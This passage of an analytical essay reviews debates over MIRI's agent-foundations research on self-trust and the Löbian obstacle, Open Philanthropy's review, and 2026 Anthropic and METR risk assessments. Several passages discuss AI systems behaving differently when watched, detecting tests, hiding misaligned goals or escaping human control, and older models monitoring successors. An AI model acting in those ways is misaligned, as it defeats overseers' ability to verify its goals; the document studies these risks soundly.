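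Yudkowsky also warned that the obstacle would remain until someone gave a computable version of the theory and worked out how a self-modifying agent would use it. Logical induction later provided a computable method and a limited kind of self-trust, but it did not show in detail how an agent would use them to rewrite itself.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's techniques for getting around the obstacle relied on proofs staying valid whatever else an agent learns. They didn't carry over to agents that reason with probabilities, because new evidence can overturn a probable conclusion. The problem of how such agents should judge their successors remained open.

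### Does an AI need near-certainty about itself?

MIRI's interest in proof came from a worry about accumulated risk. If an AI rewrote itself a billion times, and each change carried an independent one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63%. Ordinary testing can't show that a risk is as low as one in a billion. Risk doesn't accumulate like this with proofs, because if the axioms are true, the billionth proof is as reliable as the first. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff proposed something like proof only for certain changes at certain stages of development, where they thought it might be feasible because a computer chip is far more predictable than the outside world.

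Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student and later an adviser to Open Philanthropy, argued in 2013 that MIRI had not thought about the problem concretely enough. People predict their own behaviour fairly well despite Löb's theorem, and he had seen no argument that AI systems would be different. Computer scientists also routinely prove facts about programs, even though no method can do so for every program.

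Steinhardt sketched how an AI might safely replace the part of its code that chooses actions. It could sort the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and record which groups might lead to which others, including any transition it couldn't rule out. A computer can always check such a finite diagram. The AI would consider only replacements simple enough to check, so it would miss some good ones that were too complicated.

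Fallenstein replied that Steinhardt had addressed undecidability, when the obstacle was Löb's theorem. Undecidability means that an AI will fail to recognise some safe programs, which MIRI was willing to accept. Löb's theorem prevents the AI from approving a program it particularly needs, one that will itself accept later changes based on new proofs. Steinhardt's diagrams could show that a replacement chooses safe actions, but they would not by themselves show that its future proofs can be trusted. Fallenstein was right about this, but Steinhardt's broader complaint still holds, because an engineer could decide not to build an AI that approves its own changes in this way.

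To answer the point about people, Fallenstein imagined a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain that tries to make itself superintelligent through billions of small changes while keeping its values. Fallenstein thought that if the emulation relied on careful human judgement, its values would change, it would stop working, or it would become so cautious that it made few of the changes. Fallenstein knew of no way other than formal proof for it to become confident enough about most of the changes, but offered to reconsider if Steinhardt could argue convincingly that ordinary reasoning would be enough.

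Christiano agreed with Steinhardt that MIRI's account overstated the significance of Christiano's own result. But he argued that people can trust themselves sensibly without anyone understanding how they do it, and that no formal framework captured reasoning of the form "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". Steinhardt answered that human reasoning seems so far from running into Löb's theorem that the theorem is a strange place to start.

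In his essay, Christiano disputes the figure of a billion changes. Ten successive improvements of 30% make a system almost 14 times as productive. By then its earlier design work is obsolete, so the number of changes that matter is probably in the tens. Developers can group small improvements into batches worth 30% each without losing much speed.

The more changes there are, the more confidence each one requires. To keep the total risk at 1%, each of ten independent changes can carry a risk of one in a thousand, but each of a billion can carry a risk of at most one in 100 billion.

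Christiano adds that the most worrying bugs would leave a program behaving almost exactly as intended while changing its goal. He thinks such bugs are much easier to avoid than bugs in general, and that an older version of the system could monitor the new one for signs of them.

This is a good reply to the argument from large numbers and considerably weakens the case for requiring proof. But it doesn't show that a risk of one in a thousand is easy to establish, particularly if the new system might behave differently when it detects that it is being watched.

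### Do real systems inherit the faults of ideal ones?

The obstacle may be serious for agents that act only on proofs, but critics did not expect advanced AI to work that way. One Open Philanthropy reviewer expected future agents to rely on heuristics and use logic only when useful. Another thought the problem would disappear for systems that reason with probabilities and judge their own reliability from evidence, as people do.

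Soares answered that if a method wouldn't work, an approximation of it probably wouldn't work well either. He added that the construction behind the liar paradox doesn't require a system built from logic, so anyone designing heuristics that reason about themselves would need to know which kinds of self-reference are reliable.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper came with a similar defence, based on chess. A program that would play perfect chess with unlimited computing power is very far from one that can beat a grandmaster on a real computer. But someone who couldn't describe even the first program would be too confused about chess to write the second.

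A reader of the draft accepted that idealisation can be useful but doubted that MIRI had chosen the right ideal. The reader said that a self-improving AI could also be modelled as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts its own scoring of positions, and argued that the research would be worthwhile only if MIRI showed that its model was more than one of perhaps ten billion equally plausible candidates. Yudkowsky replied that he would welcome a paper on an economy that builds another economy while preserving its basic prices. He said that a first formal model was meant to let people state exactly what it couldn't do, and that a list of five important properties that tiling agents lack would be significant progress.

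That is a fair defence of the paper as a first attempt, but a weaker reason to make the subject a research priority, because one could say the same of a first attempt at any of the other models.

The mathematics also gives a reason to doubt Soares's general rule that heuristics will fail if a perfect version of them would. Under the 2013 reflection principle, and in the bridge example where an official slightly misreads the forecast, the exact ideal fails but an approximation succeeds. Soares's narrower point, that designers should know which approximations work, is more convincing. He also agreed with much of the reviewers' scepticism and expected principled probabilistic reasoning to avoid the standard paradoxes.

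Christiano doubts that the ideal is the right one. People trust their own judgement as far as experience has shown it to be trustworthy, much as they would trust a well-informed colleague, and they can overrule it when they learn more. They do this without an axiom of self-trust.

Christiano applies this to the sentence "I assign this sentence less than 50% probability." An agent that discovers it has given the sentence a probability of 49% should treat this discovery as new evidence and start believing the sentence. That doesn't give the agent a stable probability, but Christiano doesn't think trust in oneself requires one. He thinks an agent can regard its judgement as good evidence in general while recognising that it is poor evidence about a few odd sentences. He says it remains unexplained how an agent learns that a source of evidence is trustworthy, and he would study that with different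 techniques.

### Is it better to start early?

According to Soares, MIRI's researchers imagined trying to design a safe AI with practically unlimited resources, such as a computer the size of Jupiter, and looked for obstacles that they still didn't know how to overcome. Self-reference was one of them. The researchers usually chose problems this way rather than by working backwards from an imagined disaster. Soares compared such gaps in their understanding to loose threads. The symptoms might be easy to fix one at a time, but investigating the gap itself could reveal an underlying problem, as had often happened in other sciences.

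Soares admitted that the choice of thread depended on mathematical intuition that was hard to explain to outsiders. He hoped the choice would become easier to judge as MIRI built a record of solving problems or failing to.

Christiano thought this line of research could wait. For an AI that shares our values and estimates things as well as we do, the value of building a successor is one more quantity to estimate. The AI will make mistakes, but it won't predictably overestimate or underestimate that value, and it will weigh the risks as carefully as we would. Researchers will therefore probably have solved the problem by the time they can build an AI that reasons as well as people do. If they haven't, they can leave it to that AI.

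One objection is that mistakes about reasoning could be permanent. If the designers leave out some valid pattern of reasoning, the first AI may treat it as an error and build successors that reject it too. Christiano considers this unlikely, because an AI built to make accurate predictions will adopt whatever patterns of reasoning predict well. It can learn to rely on arithmetic the same way it learns to rely on laws of nature.

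His argument shows that self-improvement adds little to the problem of building a trustworthy AI. It doesn't solve that problem, because it assumes that the AI shares our values and has well-calibrated beliefs. If people can't tell whether those assumptions hold, they can't safely delegate the question to the AI. But a theory of self-trust wouldn't help them find out, so this limitation is a poor reason to prefer MIRI's approach.

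### Open Philanthropy's review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy commissioned an unusually thorough review of MIRI's research, covering five papers or results from 2015 and 2016 that MIRI had selected as particularly noteworthy. Four were about *logical uncertainty*, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove or refute. The fifth was about *reflective reasoning*, in which a system reasons about computations similar to its own.

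The 2013 result on truth and probability was not among the papers reviewed. Open Philanthropy had asked for recent work, partly to judge what newer staff could do. It also wanted to avoid papers that Christiano might have helped write, since he was one of its four technical advisers, along with Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also reviewed some of the papers, and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research.

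The reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy summed up its advisers' view by comparing the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The exception was a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, which implemented a form of reflection in HOL, a system for writing and checking formal proofs. Its external reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done this work.

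The reviewer noted that even that paper used self-updating programs as motivation but didn't try the method on one. Soares agreed, and reported that the follow-up project was going slowly because HOL itself needed more development. He said that MIRI hoped to encourage people who verify software to make tools suitable for systems that change over time, and had no intention of building an AI out of theorem provers.

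Another reviewer questioned a logical uncertainty paper's emphasis on what happens as computation grows without limit. The reviewer argued that a reasoner could miss a whole class of patterns and still be safe if it knew how uncertain to be, whereas one with excellent long-run guarantees could be dangerously overconfident when its computing budget ran out. They preferred work like double Q-learning, a method that corrects a common learning algorithm's tendency to overestimate future rewards. Soares also thought such work valuable, but expected other researchers to do it without MIRI's help.

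The advisers generally did not think that solving the problems MIRI worked on would be crucial for reducing the risks of advanced AI. There was a strong consensus that this work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 rather than $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have allowed it to hire four to six more researchers. It made the grant partly because MIRI had helped early on to draw attention to the problem of giving AI the right values, its research might improve, and its staff had spent time on the review. Open Philanthropy was also unsure of its verdict, because few people were clearly qualified to judge the research. Christiano, who had thought about these topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers.

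The review is good evidence of how those papers looked to capable outsiders, but it has two limitations. First, MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because its problems took so long to explain. Second, the result MIRI was proudest of, logical induction, was still unpublished, and only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, after hearing it presented in person.

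### Dewey's 20% and 10%

In 2017 Dewey published a longer assessment of the wider programme, which included decision theory and theories of learning as well as self-trust. The argument he found most persuasive by then was that people who lack a satisfying account of how an AI should reason will make many mistakes in designing one, and that with a sufficiently powerful AI even small mistakes could be catastrophic. This argument didn't depend on Löb's theorem or any other specific obstacle. If it is right, MIRI's work would be a kind of basic science, valuable because nobody can list the mistakes in advance.

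Dewey accepted much of this but doubted that the resulting theories would describe real systems. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for an ideal reasoner had helped anyone predict or fix a fault in an actual AI. One existing test case was AIXI, a famous mathematical definition of an agent that, given unlimited computing power, learns about any computable environment. Two accomplished researchers told Dewey that AIXI had inspired their work, but he considered this a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI promised.

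Dewey also noticed that few AI researchers had become strong supporters of the programme. Poor communication could have been the reason, since few professional philosophers had taken up MIRI's work on decision theory either, and he believed that work was a real advance. But he doubted that misunderstanding explained the AI reviewers' lack of enthusiasm, because they had mostly described the papers accurately and had praised one of them.

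Dewey estimated about a 20% chance that a mature version of the programme would significantly help people build safe AI if little other safety research took place. He lowered this to about 10% after accounting for other approaches, especially training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, because MIRI's theories would add little if those approaches succeeded. He considered the lower figure the relevant one for deciding what to fund.

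These numbers were rough judgements, and Dewey expected parts of his assessment to prove mistaken. Even a 10% chance of significantly reducing a catastrophic risk could justify funding a small research group, though not making its approach the main one. The numbers also apply to the whole programme, so we can infer very little from them about the value of solving semantic paradoxes.

### Later judgements

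In September 2018 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo named the underlying disagreement "realism about rationality". *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the debate, records that Ngo asked whether intelligence is more like momentum or more like evolutionary fitness. Physicists can write a short equation for momentum, but biologists can't write one for fitness because it depends on nearly everything about an organism and its surroundings. Ngo thought intelligence was probably more like fitness, and linked this to his scepticism about agent foundations. Not everyone agreed that this was the real point of dispute, and some researchers argued that the work could be valuable even if no exact theory of rationality existed.

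The following year the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist called the whole project noble but quixotic. In the blogger's view, MIRI was trying to solve, for every possible kind of agent, problems of trust and cooperation among humans that political philosophers and economists had struggled with for centuries. The blogger was happy for a few people to devote their lives to this, as monks might, but didn't expect them to finish by any particular date.

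Scott Garrabrant, lead author of *Logical Induction*, later disputed that MIRI had studied proof-based agents because it expected AI to be built from logic. He said the researchers were interested in agency in general and used proof-based agents because they could prove things about them. He also estimated that MIRI had averaged only about four publicly active agent-foundations researchers over a decade. The small number of researchers makes the slow progress weaker evidence that the problems are intractable, though it doesn't make the results any more useful.

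MIRI made a large research push in 2020 and 2021 that came to almost nothing, and after about 2022 it mainly warned the public and governments about the race to build superintelligent AI. By the end of 2025 it supported only a small amount of technical alignment research. Its leaders had come to think that AI was advancing too fast for technical work of any kind to be ready in time, so the change doesn't show that the agent-foundations research was mistaken. One employee, speaking personally, still considered that research a clear success for its time, because many of its ideas had become basic to how AI safety researchers discuss agency.

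Meanwhile, Ngo had changed his mind. In a history of AI alignment published in 2026, he wrote that agent foundations was the only part of the field that still consistently aimed at deep scientific understanding, and the only part he would promote without reservation. He also reported that a professor of logic considered the 2013 paper on truth and probability a groundbreaking result that belonged in every logic textbook. This praise is second-hand, comes from one unnamed logician, and is for the mathematics, but it contradicts the verdict of "unimpressive" and concerns a result that Open Philanthropy's review left out.

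Some readers of Ngo's history objected that intelligence is probably too complicated for a theory like those in physics. Ngo replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin, and that a subject often looks messy because nobody understands it yet. That is true, but both examples come from subjects where someone did find a simple theory, and Ngo conceded that some fields have never found one. An early contributor to agent foundations saw little connection between the field and the AI systems now under development, and described the field as an extremely enjoyable branch of mathematics and philosophy.

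### Trusting the AI systems of 2026

The leading AI systems of 2026 were built with deep learning, which looks much like the scenario in which Open Philanthropy's advisers expected MIRI's work to help least. Some of these systems have proved major mathematical theorems without being given a formal theory of self-trust, which suggests that an AI can reason extremely well without one. In many cases a separate program checks the proof line by line, so mathematicians don't have to trust the AI that found it.

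This supports Steinhardt and Christiano, but it doesn't refute MIRI's claim that the Löb problem had to be solved to build an AI that would keep its goals as it rewrote itself. The Löbian obstacle was never a prediction that AI would be bad at mathematics. In the 2013 discussion of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft, one participant had already pointed out that nobody thought solving the problem was necessary to build a generally intelligent AI.

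What happens when AI systems help build their successors is now a practical question. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the section on AI that automates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

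Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses evidence rather than proof to argue that severe hidden misalignment, meaning goals that conflict with what the developers intended, is unlikely in its models. The evidence comes from experience with earlier models, knowledge of how the company trained the new ones, and tests of their behaviour. The report also includes a review in which Claude, Anthropic's own model, evaluates the risk assessment. This approach is close to the kind of trust Christiano described, which rests on a record of observed behaviour rather than an axiom. Anthropic acknowledges that the record might mislead because models may have more hidden ability than the company believes, may notice that they are being tested more often than it thinks, or may change suddenly as they get larger.

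METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They did not think the report gave enough evidence to rule out misalignment with confidence. Their review was fairly brief and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it shows that Anthropic hadn't made a convincing case, but doesn't show that nobody could. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes more generally that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control, and that when a model scores well on an alignment test, it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught it to pass the test.

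MIRI's researchers could fairly take this as support for their view that testing doesn't easily produce high confidence. Christiano had hoped that normal empirical methods would produce fairly high confidence, but according to METR, they had not yet done so for Anthropic's models.

A better theory of truth or self-trust would not necessarily have closed the gap. When METR's researchers evaluate one of Anthropic's models, they are not judging themselves, so neither Tarski's theorem nor Löb's limits them. They still couldn't confidently rule out misalignment. The most natural explanation is that nobody knows how to tell what goals a neural network has, or how to describe safe goals precisely enough to prove that a network has them. An AI with a perfect solution to the Löbian obstacle would face the same difficulty when evaluating its successor.
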